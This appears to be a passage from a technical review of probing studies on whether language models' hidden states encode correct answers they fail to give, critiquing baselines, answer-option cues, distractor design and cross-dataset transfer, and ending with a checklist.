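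A four-way probe has four lists of weights. Adding the same vector to all four changes every score equally and leaves the choice of option unchanged, so the researchers first subtracted the average of the four lists. The remaining lists span a subspace of at most three dimensions, and each probe has its own. To compare two such subspaces, they computed the principal angles θ_i from

cos θ_i = the i-th singular value of Q_Aᵀ Q_B

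where the columns of Q_A and Q_B are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the two subspaces. For two lines, this is the ordinary angle between them. An average of 0° means that the subspaces are identical, and 90° means that every direction in one is perpendicular to every direction in the other. Two random subspaces of this size averaged 88.7°, because random directions are nearly always almost perpendicular in a space of about 4,000 dimensions.

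On TruthfulQA, GSM8K and the algorithmic BBH tasks, the average angle between the knowledge and prediction subspaces was 60° to 80° in the early to middle layers. It rose to nearly 90° in the late layers, about the same as for random subspaces. Park and colleagues conclude that the model represents the correct answer and its own choice in separate directions. Their intervention, KAPPA, edits the hidden states so that the model's choice follows the knowledge probe.

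Probes with perpendicular weights can still pick up the same signal. Suppose every hidden state has two numbers that are always equal, such as (1, 1) for one question and (−1, −1) for another. Weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, yet they give exactly the same scores. A second measure in the paper, centred kernel alignment (CKA), detects this kind of overlap by measuring how similarly two projections arrange the same questions. It runs from 0 to 1 and was between 0.4 and 0.8 for the two probes, compared with at most about 0.2 for random subspaces. The two signals therefore overlap considerably, even in layers where the weights are nearly perpendicular.

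Noise in the probes' weights could also widen the angle. Mehrafarin and Konstas found that probes trained on different folds of the same data can have noticeably different weights despite almost the same accuracy. Training two knowledge probes on separate halves of the questions and measuring the angle between them would give a better baseline than random subspaces.

Across eight benchmarks, the angle between the knowledge and prediction probes was larger where the knowledge probe agreed less with the model. The rank correlation was 0.976 in Llama and 0.619 in Qwen, where it was not statistically significant. Part of this relationship would probably appear whatever caused the model's errors. A knowledge probe that agrees with the model on 98% of prompts, as on ARC-Challenge, computes nearly the same thing as a prediction probe, so the two are likely to have similar weights. The correlation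 therefore adds little evidence that separate directions cause the errors.

### Ranking answers the model rarely produces

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) studies questions that come with no options, and defines knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above plausible incorrect ones. Its measure, K, is the share of a question's correct–incorrect answer pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. An external score may use only the model's output probabilities, whereas an internal score may use its hidden states. Under the paper's definition, a model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external one, by a statistically significant margin. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 for a question if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise.

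Three external scores served as comparisons for a linear probe on the hidden states of each question-answer pair. The first was the probability that the model produces the answer, and the second was the same probability corrected for length. The third, P(True), was the probability that the model calls an answer true when shown the question with that one proposed answer.

One question in the study was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. In Gemma 2 9B, the probability of producing each answer ranked three pairs correctly, for a K of 0.375. K was 0.25 with the correction for length, 0.625 with P(True), and 1 with the probe, which ranked all eight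 pairs correctly.

However, the probe gave "Volvo" a score of only 0.080, barely above the 0.065 for "BMW Group", and its highest score for any answer was 0.465. A threshold of 0.5 would have rejected all six answers. A K of 1 shows that the order is right but doesn't measure the probe's confidence.

The full study used about 1,700 test questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues had the model generate one answer by choosing the most likely token at each step, then sampled 1,000 more. Another language model marked the answers by comparing them with the correct one. For 64% of questions, the samples did not include the exact correct answer from the dataset, so the researchers added it.

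The probe was trained mainly on questions that the model had answered correctly. The model's own answer served as the correct example, and an incorrect answer sampled from the model as the wrong one. This is a sensible way to make the labels reflect something the model knows. However, the correct example was always the answer the model favoured, so the probe could have learned to detect how likely an answer was. That alone would not explain the results, since the probe outperformed the answer probabilities.

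In all 12 combinations of three models and four kinds of question, the probe gave a higher K than any external score. Its average advantage over the best external score was 40%, ranging from 14% in Llama 3 8B to 57% in Gemma. These differences are relative, so a K of 0.70 for the probe and 0.50 for the best external score would be a 40% advantage.

Adding missing correct answers by hand puts the probability of producing an answer at a disadvantage as a score, because the model hardly ever produces the answers that are added. P(True) doesn't have this disadvantage. It was the best external score in every setting, so the average of 40% is a comparison with P(True) and doesn't depend on the model's failure to produce the answers.

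In about 9% of questions, the probe ranked the added answer above every incorrect one, although the model had not produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts. Random scores would rarely put the added answer first if the samples contained dozens of different wrong answers. The probe had also learned only from answers that the model produced, so it could not simply have learned to recognise the dataset's wording. Still, ranking "Volvo Buses" first among listed companies is easier than recalling the name without a list.

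A large advantage in K also does not guarantee many more correct answers. Gekhman and colleagues had the probe choose the best of the answers that the model had produced:

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest token at each step | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% |
| Most probable sampled answer | 23.6% | 20.0% | 23.2% |
| Probe's choice of sampled answer | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% |
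| Probe's choice, with the correct answer added | 34.5% | 33.9% | 27.6% |

The probe's advantage in K was largest in Gemma, but there it chose correctly only half a percentage point more often than the model's own probabilities did. Moving a correct answer up the list always improves K, but it improves accuracy only if the answer reaches the top. The table leaves out P(True), the strongest external score, so it doesn't show whether the probe beats that score at choosing an answer.

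### Why the two studies disagree about facts

Park and colleagues found almost no gap on most of their knowledge benchmarks, while Gekhman and colleagues found one in every set of factual questions they tried. The results are compatible because the studies used different questions and compared hidden states with different outputs.

In a lettered prompt, the model sees the candidate answers and only has to recognise the right one. In the study by Gekhman and colleagues, two of the external scores require the model to produce the answer, while for P(True) the model sees one proposed answer at a time. P(True) did better than the other two, which suggests that asking the model to check an answer brings out some knowledge that it doesn't show when it writes freely. Listing several answers together might bring out more.

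The questions also differ in difficulty. Qwen and Llama answered 90.9% and 85.0% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly, which leaves few errors for a probe to correct. The three models that Gekhman and colleagues tested produced the right answer to only about one question in five.

Third, the two groups trained their probes differently. Park and colleagues trained theirs to predict a letter from one hidden state for the whole list. Gekhman and colleagues trained theirs on a hidden state for each answer, mostly using facts that the model appeared to know. The probe from Gekhman and colleagues may simply be better at finding knowledge.

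One could separate these explanations by taking a few hundred of the obscure questions, listing each correct answer with three wrong answers that the model produced, and running both kinds of probe. If the lettered answers matched Gekhman and colleagues' probe, the gap in their study would come mainly from how they measured the model's output. Their definition requires an internal score to beat *every* external score, but they tested only three external scores.

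### The output baseline can create a gap

The effect of the output measure is easiest to see in two studies that tested the same models. Armstrong and colleagues scored each option separately, corrected for length, and compared the scores with their correctness direction. Park and colleagues used lettered prompts and a knowledge probe.

| Model and benchmark | Separate scoring | Correctness direction | Lettered prompt | Knowledge probe |
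|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ARC-Challenge | 48.0% | 80.0% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Challenge | 45.6% | 59.0% | 85.0% | 85.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 39.5% | 81.2% | 58.8% | 80.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 80.4% | 56.7% | 76.3% |

On ARC-Challenge, Qwen's correctness direction is 32 points more accurate than separate scoring. Armstrong and colleagues take gains like this as a sign that the model's representation contains more information about correctness than its output uses. But the same model answers 90.9% of questions correctly when the prompt lists the options and it replies with a label, which is 11 points better than the direction.

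Park and colleagues used three options per question, while Armstrong and colleagues used four. Assuming Qwen knows some answers and guesses the rest, 90.9% with three options corresponds to about 90% with four. Dropping an option could have a larger effect if the missing one was often the most tempting, but it is unlikely to explain the whole 43-point gap between the two baselines. The advantage of the correctness direction on ARC-Challenge is therefore more evidence of the weakness of separate scoring on exam questions than of hidden knowledge.

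On TruthfulQA, Qwen's direction and knowledge probe both score about 80%, although they use different prompts and the studies selected the wrong options differently. The gap to the model's own answers is 42 points with separate scoring and still 21 points with the lettered prompt, which is the better baseline. TruthfulQA is therefore more likely than ARC-Challenge to show knowledge that the model doesn't use in its answers, provided that its options contain no cues that a probe could learn from the answer key.

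A researcher should compare the probe with the strongest available output baseline and also report the others. They should use validation questions to choose the prompt format, just as they do to choose the layer. If they test 32 layers of hidden states but only one prompt, the comparison favours the probe.

### When working it out beats the probe

The model's output can also be much more accurate than the probe, as it is on mathematical word problems. On the multiple-choice version of GSM8K, Qwen 2.5 7B answered 47.8% of questions correctly when it had to choose an option immediately, and its knowledge probe reached 50.3%. When Park and colleagues gave the model the questions without options and let it write freely, it answered 91.6% correctly, as graded by another language model.

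The probe scores 2.5 points above the model's answers but more than 41 points below its written solutions. As on MathQA, the probe reads the hidden state before the model has written any steps, so it is misleading to call the 2.5 points a gap between what the model knows and what it answers.

Either free writing or multiple choice can be the stronger baseline, depending on the dataset. On TruthfulQA, Qwen was right 58.8% of the time with options and 41.7% without them, probably because the prompt no longer contained the right answer. On the BBQ questions about age, it scored 83.2% with options and 89.7% without them. The knowledge probe scored 92.5% on these questions, which is 9.3 points better than the multiple-choice answers but only 2.8 points better than the written ones.

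### A more flexible reader

Chételat and colleagues separated the effect of extra training from that of extra hidden states. On Llama 3 70B, they compared their neural network, which takes the last token's hidden states at all layers as input, with several simpler methods. One was a logistic regression on the scores the model gives to the answer letters. It uses only the model's output but is trained on the same labelled questions, so it can correct a bias towards a particular letter. Another was a logistic regression on the last layer's hidden state. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the model with QLoRA, which trains a small number of added weights.

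| Benchmark | Model's own answers | Regression on letter scores | Regression on last layer | Network on all layers | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 36.5% | 36.9% | 44.1% | 47.2% | 48.5% |
| CosmosQA | 78.4% | 79.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 90.7% |
| MMLU | 73.9% | 73.8% | 65.9% | 74.1% | 75.0% |
| MedMCQA | 83.6% | 83.8% | 81.5% | 84.0% | 89.8% |
| LogiQA | 64.3% | 64.5% | 60.8% | 66.6% | 69.3% |
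| HellaSwag | 82.2% | 83.6% | 81.5% | 87.2% | 95.5% |

AQuA contains algebra word problems, CosmosQA tests common-sense reading comprehension, and MedMCQA contains medical exam questions.

The regression on letter scores never improved accuracy by more than 1.4 points, so a bias towards certain letters explains little of the network's gain. That gain was largest on AQuA, at 10.8 points, and smallest on MMLU, at 0.2 points, which is well within the margin of error. The MMLU result fits the small gaps that Park and colleagues found on most knowledge benchmarks, even though this model is about nine times as large as theirs. Chételat and colleagues found the largest gains on the benchmarks where the model was least confident.

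The AQuA result is harder to interpret because part of the network's gain may come from training on more than 68,000 AQuA questions. But the regression on the last layer also gained 7.6 points on AQuA, so a linear model could extract at least some of the additional information.

On the other five benchmarks, the regression on the last layer did worse than the model, by 8 points on MMLU. Even with about 100,000 questions, training did not find weights as good as the model's own. Wang and colleagues may have had the same problem on LogiQA. If a probe scores below the model, a researcher should therefore suspect the probe's training before concluding anything about the layer. A probe that scores above the model is also worth comparing with a regression on the letter scores, since both learn from the same answer key.

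### Predicting whether the model will be right

Some probes, like those that Kazei trained, predict whether the model's answer will be right instead of looking for the correct option. A question-only probe does this before the model starts to answer. Its label is

z = 1 if the model's answer matches the answer key, and 0 otherwise

Two models can therefore need different labels for the same question. *No Answer Needed* (2026) used trivia questions to train linear probes of this kind on models from three families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also worked on other knowledge datasets, where they outperformed both the models' stated confidence and methods without access to hidden states. Their performance stopped improving in the middle layers, and they generalised poorly to questions requiring mathematical reasoning. For models that sometimes replied "I don't know", that reply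 correlated strongly with the probe's score.

The correlation suggests that the probes measure something like the model's confidence, but they do not measure the knowledge-prediction gap. If such a probe correctly predicts that a model will miss the seeds question, that doesn't indicate that the hidden states mark pumpkin as the answer, because the probe would make the same prediction if the model had no information about seeds. The probe could help a system decide when to abstain or look something up, but it cannot supply a missing answer.

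Such a probe may also succeed by recognising hard questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tested this with Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. The model had to judge from a few facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown. After the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, a probe predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758. The probabilities of the tokens written so far gave an AUROC of 0.515.

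On a second set of 1,164 harder questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.683. Token probabilities combined with simple features of the question, such as its length and the number of steps in the proof, gave 0.681, so difficulty could account for much of the probe's result across questions. The study also compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question, which keeps difficulty constant, and the probe scored the correct one higher in 74% of 73 pairs. However, a simple classifier using only the words of the prompt and the same 48 tokens reached 75%, so the signal was real but could be detected without the hidden states.

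Another test in the same study used a probe trained on the first set of questions to predict which option the model would eventually give, so by its labels it was a prediction probe. On 155 wrong answers, the probe picked the correct option 69.7% of the time and the option the model gave only 17.4% of the time.

A prediction probe can also behave like a knowledge probe, probably for much the same reason that the knowledge probe on MMLU STEM behaved like a prediction probe. About 88% of the model's usable answers were correct, so the option it gave and the correct option were usually the same in training, and the probe could learn whichever was easier to read at that point. Among answers to the same question that ended in different options, the probe matched each answer's own option only 54% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance. The probe seems to have read the option the question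 implied rather than the one a particular line of reasoning was heading toward.

The correct option could be linearly decoded from the hidden states on most of these errors, but this does not establish that the model knew the right option and then gave a wrong one. The questions came from a template, so the probe itself may have learned which patterns of facts and rules go with "true", "false" or "unknown". Chance also affected the model's answers, because the study sampled four for each question, and one wrong answer alongside three right ones does not show a meaningful gap between what the model knows and what it answers. A fairer test would compare the probe with the option that the model gives most often over many samples, and count only the questions on which that option is wrong.

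## Ruling out cues in the options and the format

If the correct options in a test are usually longer or more cautiously worded than the distractors, a knowledge probe can pick many of them without using any of the model's knowledge of the subject. Held-out questions would not reveal this, because they contain the same cues as the training questions. A control task with shuffled labels would not reveal it either, because shuffling breaks the link between wording and correctness.

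### Answering without the question

Language models can exploit such cues even without a probe. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) removed the question from multiple-choice prompts and kept the lettered options, which in the seeds question are "human", "pumpkin", "soda can" and "leaf". They tested Llama 2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2 on ARC-Challenge, MMLU and HellaSwag, with 5 to 25 solved examples in each prompt. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model did significantly better than always guessing the most common letter. The highest accuracy was Llama's 58.5% on HellaSwag, 33 points above that baseline.

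HellaSwag is the only one of the three benchmarks where people wrote the correct options and a language model wrote the distractors, so style alone may separate them. The network trained by Chételat and colleagues had many labelled examples from which to learn this difference, which could explain part of its 5-point gain on HellaSwag. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that models can often choose the correct option on popular benchmarks without seeing the question. It proposes removing the options and having a second model compare the free-form reply with a reference answer.

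To test whether memorised answers explained the models' success, Balepur and colleagues kept the question but replaced all four options with the correct one, left them blank, or removed them. A model that had memorised the correct letter could still give it, but accuracy exceeded the baseline only once, and only slightly.

They then showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was true or false. If a model called both pumpkin and leaf true, it scored 1/2 for that question, the chance of guessing correctly between them. On ARC and MMLU, these scores were lower than the accuracy with all four options shown together, so the models must also have compared options with one another. For example, an option can stand out because it is the only even number and the other three are odd.

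Models could also guess the missing question. In one experiment, Llama wrote a question to fit the ARC options and then answered it. In 43 cases, it chose the correct option and its question had an answer among the four. In 42% of these, its question meant the same as the original. A model that works out from the options "pumpkin" and "soda can" that the question is about seeds is using knowledge, so success without the question does not always come from a superficial cue.

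The models in these experiments saw at most 25 solved examples. A probe trained on 800 questions has far more opportunity to learn which wording goes with correct options, so these results may understate how accurate a probe can be using the options alone.

### Measuring the cues with a probe

An options-only probe measures how well the correct answer can be predicted from the options alone. The researcher deletes the question, runs the options through the same frozen decoder, and repeats the probing procedure, including the choice of layer. If each option is scored separately, the inputs are just "Answer: pumpkin", "Answer: leaf", and so on.

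Suppose the original probe is right on 74% of questions, the options-only probe is right on 45%, and chance is 25%. The original probe is then 49 points above chance, and 29 of those points require the question. This is a cautious estimate of the question's contribution, because the model may infer some questions from their options, and the original probe may not use every cue that the options-only probe uses.

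A classifier without access to hidden states can help identify the cues. It might use each option's length, its position, and whether it contains a negation or a word such as "usually". If this classifier also reaches 45%, these features are enough to match the options-only probe's accuracy without the decoder.

In a slightly different check, the researcher leaves the original probe unchanged and keeps the old labels, but pairs each set of options with a question from elsewhere in the test. "Pumpkin" still counts as correct, although the prompt now asks about planets. If the probe still picks the old answers far more often than chance, it relies on the options. If accuracy falls to 25%, the probe probably depends on the question, though the mismatched pairs might also have produced hidden states outside the range the probe was trained on.

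The most decisive test gives the same four options to four questions with different answers:

- What contains seeds? (pumpkin)
- What can talk? (human)
- What holds a drink? (soda can)
- What falls from trees in autumn? (leaf)

If the options stay in the same order, any method that ignores the question must choose the same option for all four questions in a set. It will be right exactly once, so its accuracy is 25% however strong the cues are. Balepur and colleagues recommend a similar design, in which pairs of nearly identical items have different answers. Writing such questions takes work, but even a hundred sets would make a useful test.

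### What this does to the gains on TruthfulQA

Probes made some of their largest gains over models' own answers on TruthfulQA. But its answer options contain cues that a probe can learn, so those gains are not good evidence of unused knowledge. Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed in 2025 that simple heuristics can solve much of the multiple-choice version without using the question.

An invented item in the style of the benchmark has the options "A pumpkin grows in your stomach", "You get appendicitis", "You become immune to poison" and "Nothing in particular happens". Most readers would choose the last one without seeing the question, which is about swallowing a pumpkin seed. A benchmark built around misconceptions tends to pair dramatic false answers with dull true ones.

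The probe learns from the answer key that dull answers are usually right, while the model gets the same options with no indication of this. This gives the probe an advantage unrelated to what the model knows about pumpkin seeds. A fairer comparison would first give the model about two dozen solved TruthfulQA questions.

Published transfer results fit this explanation. In the three smaller models that Armstrong and colleagues tested, the direction from ARC-Challenge improved TruthfulQA results by only 12% to 34% as much as the direction calibrated on TruthfulQA, so most of the improvement depended on calibrating with TruthfulQA examples. Armstrong and colleagues interpret this as a separate representation of "calibrated truthfulness", but a direction for cautious wording would give the same result, and they report no options-only control.

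To check whether their results depended on the choice of distractors, Park and colleagues redrew the distractors in the test questions ten times. The performance of their intervention varied little, with standard deviations of 1.3 to 2.5, so a lucky draw is unlikely to explain the results. But redrawing would not remove a style shared by most of TruthfulQA's false answers.

The same doubt applies to the AUROC of up to 0.98 that Sadeghi and Becker obtained from TruthfulQA answers. A gain of 20 points, or even 40, can't be credited to the model's knowledge until someone has subtracted what an options-only probe achieves on the same questions, though the hidden states may still encode knowledge of the answers.

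### When the labels teach a policy

In BBQ, the cue is a single recurring option, "undetermined", which the knowledge probes chose far more often than Llama 3.1 8B did.

Most of Llama's errors come from naming a person when the correct answer is "undetermined". On the age questions, it chose "undetermined" 13% of the time, the lowest share reported. If that answer is correct on half the questions, Llama wrongly named a person on at least 37% of all age questions, and its total error rate there was 40%. On the religion questions, where it chose "undetermined" more often, the same mistake accounts for at least 23 of its 32 percentage points of error. The probe's advantage therefore lies mostly in identifying when no one should be named.

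Whether "undetermined" is the right answer depends partly on how much evidence the test's writers require. They may want "undetermined" unless the passage settles the matter, even where a reader may think it makes one person the likelier answer. The probe learns the writers' standard from the answer key, whereas the model has to answer without being given it.

However, the probe did not simply learn to favour "undetermined". It was right on 89.1% of the age questions. If "undetermined" is the answer to half of them, the probe must have been right on at least 78% of each half, so it could usually distinguish questions that the passage settled from those it did not. It may have done this without understanding the passage. For instance, passages that settle the question may be longer because they contain an extra fact.

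One useful check would be to compare the probe with a classifier that uses only passage length and the position of "undetermined". Another would be to put the policy in the prompt, for example "choose 'undetermined' unless the passage states the answer", and test the model again. If Llama's accuracy rose to nearly 89%, the original gap would have been due more to a missing instruction than to unused knowledge.

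### Format as a stand-in for content

Cues can also come from the way a study combines datasets. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish three kinds of reasoning in Qwen3-14B. They took 250 questions from each of three datasets and labelled LogiQA 2.0 deductive, ARC-Challenge inductive, and αNLI abductive, since αNLI asks which of two hypotheses best explains some observations. Probe accuracy at the last token of the prompt was near chance in the early layers and reached 100% at layer 32 of 40.

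All the deductive questions came from one dataset, all the inductive ones from another and all the abductive ones from a third. A probe for the dataset has exactly the same labels as a probe for the kind of reasoning, and both scored 100%, so the score is not strong evidence that the model represents the three kinds of reasoning differently.

Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to remove the part of each hidden state that they could predict from the dataset, the number of options and the length of the model's response. New probes on the remainder scored about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for chance. The researchers conclude that format explains the entire separation.

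That conclusion goes too far, because the result was almost guaranteed. Removing what the dataset predicts amounts to subtracting each dataset's average from its hidden states, which leaves all three groups with the same average. When the averages are equal, the best logistic regression gives every question the same three probabilities, so it can do no better than chance. This would happen even if the model represented deduction and induction differently, because the subtraction would remove that difference too. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may discard genuine signal. They leave to later work a version that removes only what the number of options and the response length predict.

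Their other controls are weaker evidence than they seem. When they kept only LogiQA and ARC, which both have four options, the probe remained nearly perfect, so the number of options is not the whole explanation. They also report that a classifier given only the number of options was 33.3% accurate, and take this as a sign that the feature is easy to exploit. That figure is probably a mistake. αNLI is the only dataset with two options, so the classifier should always identify it and guess between the other two datasets, for an accuracy of about 67%.

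The study shows that, with this design, nobody can tell whether a perfect probe has detected the kind of reasoning or the dataset. Because these two labels always coincide, no statistical correction can separate them. Separating them requires different data, such as deductive and inductive questions written in the same format by the same people.

Knowledge probes partly avoid this problem because each question has a correct option and several wrong ones, so recognising the dataset does not help choose between them. The problem returns if the correct and wrong options have different origins, as in HellaSwag, or when researchers take correct answers from a dataset and wrong ones from the model's own output.

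Probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly are more exposed to such cues. Qwen3-14B answered 73.2% of questions correctly on LogiQA, 93.6% on ARC and 91.2% on αNLI. A probe that recognised only the dataset, and scored each question by the model's accuracy on that dataset, would have an AUROC of about 0.69 across all 750 questions. It would still be unable to tell right answers from wrong ones within any dataset. Reporting the AUROC separately for each dataset would reveal this.

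### Distractors that are too easy

Rejecting "soda can" takes little knowledge of pumpkins. If most distractors are this implausible, a probe can succeed by detecting odd sentences, and such a probe will fail when the wrong options are believable.

In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) tested this on the dataset that Azaria and Mitchell had used for their truth probes. Most of its false statements are true ones with a random wrong value swapped in, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". Servedio and colleagues first replicated the original experiments. Like Azaria and Mitchell, they trained a small neural network as the probe on all topics but one and tested it on the topic left out.

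They then built a harder version. For each true statement, they inserted every alternative value in the dataset and computed the perplexity of each resulting sentence, which is lower when the model assigns the text a higher probability. As a rough check that the model knew a fact, they kept it only if the true version was among the 10% with the lowest perplexity. They kept only false versions with a perplexity less than 1.1 times that of the true one, and sampled mostly from those with the lowest perplexity. In the final set, the false statements often had lower perplexity than the true ones, so a probe could no longer succeed by detecting low perplexity.

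For a still harder test, they asked the model each TriviaQA question ten times and had GPT-4o mini mark the answers. They kept questions that the model answered correctly about half the time and trained and tested the probe on those answers. These are the accuracies for layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, where chance is about 50%:

| Source of the false statements | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random wrong values | 83% |
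| Plausible wrong values, probe trained on random ones | 74% |
| Plausible wrong values, probe trained on plausible ones | 77% |
| The model's own wrong answers | 59% |

Plausible alternatives reduced accuracy by 6 to 9 points on average, but the size of the drop varied. The accuracy of the probe trained on random values fell from 92% to 89% on cities and from 79% to 58% on animals. The probe had apparently relied heavily on odd sentences in the animal set, but its success on cities did not depend on them. The original finding still holds, but in a weaker form.

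The drop to 59% is harder to interpret because the wrong answers now came from the model and the questions were also changed to ones it got wrong half the time. Servedio and colleagues take a mixture of right and wrong answers to mean that the model has the knowledge but tends to hallucinate. But a model that gives two candidates similar probabilities would produce the same mixture, and then there would be little knowledge for a probe to find. Errors by GPT-4o mini would lower the score further.

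Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe mainly on questions that the model had answered correctly, and it did well at distinguishing correct answers from the model's own wrong answers. So some probes work even when the distractors are plausible, and success is much more informative in that case than when they are implausible.

In the seeds question, replacing human, soda can and leaf with mushroom, carrot and potato would make all four options things sold at a vegetable stall. The researcher should also check the probabilities the model gives the options under separate scoring. If the most probable option is correct on about a quarter of the questions, picking it will not beat chance, and a probe that still finds the correct option must be using something other than which option is most probable.

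### Transfer to another dataset

Testing a probe on a different dataset can detect cues the researcher never thought of. If the probe has learned the habits of one group of question writers, it should fail on questions by another group. But it could also fail for other reasons, such as having too little training data or because the model represents correctness differently in different subjects.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, tested whether linear probes transfer between seven datasets. For each dataset, they had a model write its own answers and trained a probe to tell correct answers from incorrect ones using the activations at the token that ends the answer. Their main results are for the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B. Probes transferred among three sets of factual questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), but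 they transferred poorly to and from biology and mathematics.

Training on more tasks did not solve the problem. A probe trained on six datasets and tested on the seventh did substantially worse than one trained on the seventh. A more flexible probe, made of 16 small networks, did no better. At the default threshold, probes trained on six datasets accepted an average of 52% of correct answers and 34% of incorrect ones on the remaining dataset, which would make them unreliable for checking answers on a new task.

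These probes compare answers to different questions, so they can use signs that a question is hard. Those signs probably differ between trivia and arithmetic. A probe that compares options within a question cannot use them, so it may transfer better.

Armstrong and colleagues provide a test with answer options. They applied their ARC-Challenge direction to 300 questions from each of four MMLU subjects:

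| MMLU subject | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 42.7% | 60.7% | 60.7% |
| World history | 44.7% | 56.1% | 65.0% |
| Chemistry | 26.6% | 36.9% | 38.4% |
| Physics | 25.8% | 36.4% | 30.5% |

Random guessing would score 25%. The direction worked well in biology and history, but for Llama it was close to useless in physics and chemistry. The world history result is the most impressive because ARC contains no history and different people wrote its questions. A general cue could still contribute. For example, correct options might be longer in both tests.

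On HellaSwag, the ARC direction scored 11.0 to 26.7 points below the models' own answers. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the signal for a plausible continuation may point slightly against the signal for factual correctness. The drop alone does not show this. Their baseline, separate scoring, suits HellaSwag unusually well, so a direction unrelated to the right continuation would also score far below it.

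### How similar two directions are

Both studies also measured the cosine between directions from different tasks. Azizian and colleagues found values below 0.5 for most pairs of probes and above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Armstrong and colleagues compared directions for ARC, MMLU biology and TruthfulQA. The highest cosine across their five models was 0.31, and in Llama 3.1 8B none exceeded 0.10. Both papers describe the directions as orthogonal or nearly so.

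To judge these numbers, one needs to know what unrelated directions would give. For two random directions in d dimensions, the cosine averages 0 with a standard deviation of

1 / √d

In Llama 3.1 8B, d is 4,096, so the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.10 is small, but it is more than six standard deviations above zero. Two random directions in this many dimensions practically never have a cosine of 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees.

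Real hidden states vary much more along some directions than others, so unrelated tasks may give larger cosines than the formula predicts. If nearly all the variation lay in 100 dimensions, the standard deviation would be 0.1, and a cosine of 0.10 could easily arise by chance. Shuffling the labels within each question and recomputing both directions a few hundred times would give a proper baseline.

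Noise has the opposite effect. A direction estimated from 50 questions is only partly accurate, so even two directions for the same task will have a cosine well below 1. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) that Armstrong and colleagues report gives a rough idea of how far below. With N calibration questions in each of two separate samples, the expected cosine is about

1 − (d / N) / SNR²

For Llama 3.1 8B, with an SNR of 11.2, this is 1 − 81.9/125.4, or about 0.35, so two ARC directions from different sets of 50 questions would look far from identical. If the other directions are equally noisy, a cosine of 0.10 between two tasks should be compared with 0.35 rather than 1. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the same calculation gives about 0.68, which may partly explain why its directions for different tasks appear more alike than Llama's.

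The transfer results also show that a low cosine does not always mean separate signals. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the cosine between the ARC and biology directions was below 0.16, but the ARC direction still reached 60.7% accuracy on the biology questions. The biology direction reached only 40.3%, no better than the model's own answers. MMLU provides only 10 to 30 biology questions for calibration, so the biology direction was probably mostly noise.

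Azizian and colleagues found that probes with more similar weights transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59. Similarity therefore accounts for only about a third of the variation in transfer (0.59² is 0.35), although they treat low similarity as the cause of failed transfer. Accuracy on the new dataset is the better measure because it directly tests whether the probe still works.

### When transfer succeeds

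Several probes work beyond their training data. Wong and colleagues' probes, trained on school science, ranked the options perfectly on a task about colours stated in the prompt. In the Apple study, probes trained on one factual dataset worked on the others. The ARC direction worked on world history. These results are hard to explain by cues found in only one test.

Park and colleagues found mostly weak transfer between benchmarks, with some exceptions. They used probes from one dataset to edit the model's hidden states on another, and measured how much the edit increased agreement between the model and the knowledge probe. Probes from the language tasks in BBH increased agreement on GSM8K by 4.8 points, and probes from TruthfulQA increased it on the BBQ age questions by 5.7 points. They did not measure the probes' accuracy on the new dataset.

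In the second result, the probes cannot have learned only which label to favour, because the two benchmarks use different labels (1 to 4 and A to C) and different numbers of options. But they may have learned to favour the least committal option, which is often correct in both benchmarks. A probe that gives a high score to "nothing in particular happens" might also give one to "undetermined", and this would look like transfer of knowledge. Testing the TruthfulQA probes only on BBQ questions that do have an answer would distinguish transfer of knowledge from a bias towards noncommittal options.

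A more detailed result is harder to attribute to wording. When Park and colleagues applied probes from GSM8K or the algorithmic BBH tasks to the language tasks, the newly correct answers were mostly in subtasks that require logic, such as working out dates, with fewer in subtasks such as recommending films. This suggests the probes picked up something connected with a skill, although it may be narrower than correctness in general.

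### A checklist for a knowledge probe

1. **Options-only probe.** Remove the question, retrain the probe at every layer, and report its accuracy next to the original. Only the difference between the two clearly depends on the question.
2. **Shuffled questions.** Keep the original probe and pair the options with unrelated questions. Accuracy well above chance means that the probe relies on the options. Where possible, also write several questions with different answers for the same options.
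3. **Matched distractors.** Use wrong options of the same type, length and style as the correct one, and about as probable to the model. Include some that the model itself produced, on questions that it usually gets right.
4. **New dataset.** Fix the probe and the layer, then test them on questions by different writers, with a different format and no shared habit such as a frequent "undetermined". If the probe fails, train a new one on the new dataset before concluding that the model lacks the answers.

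## Testing whether the model has and uses what the probe finds

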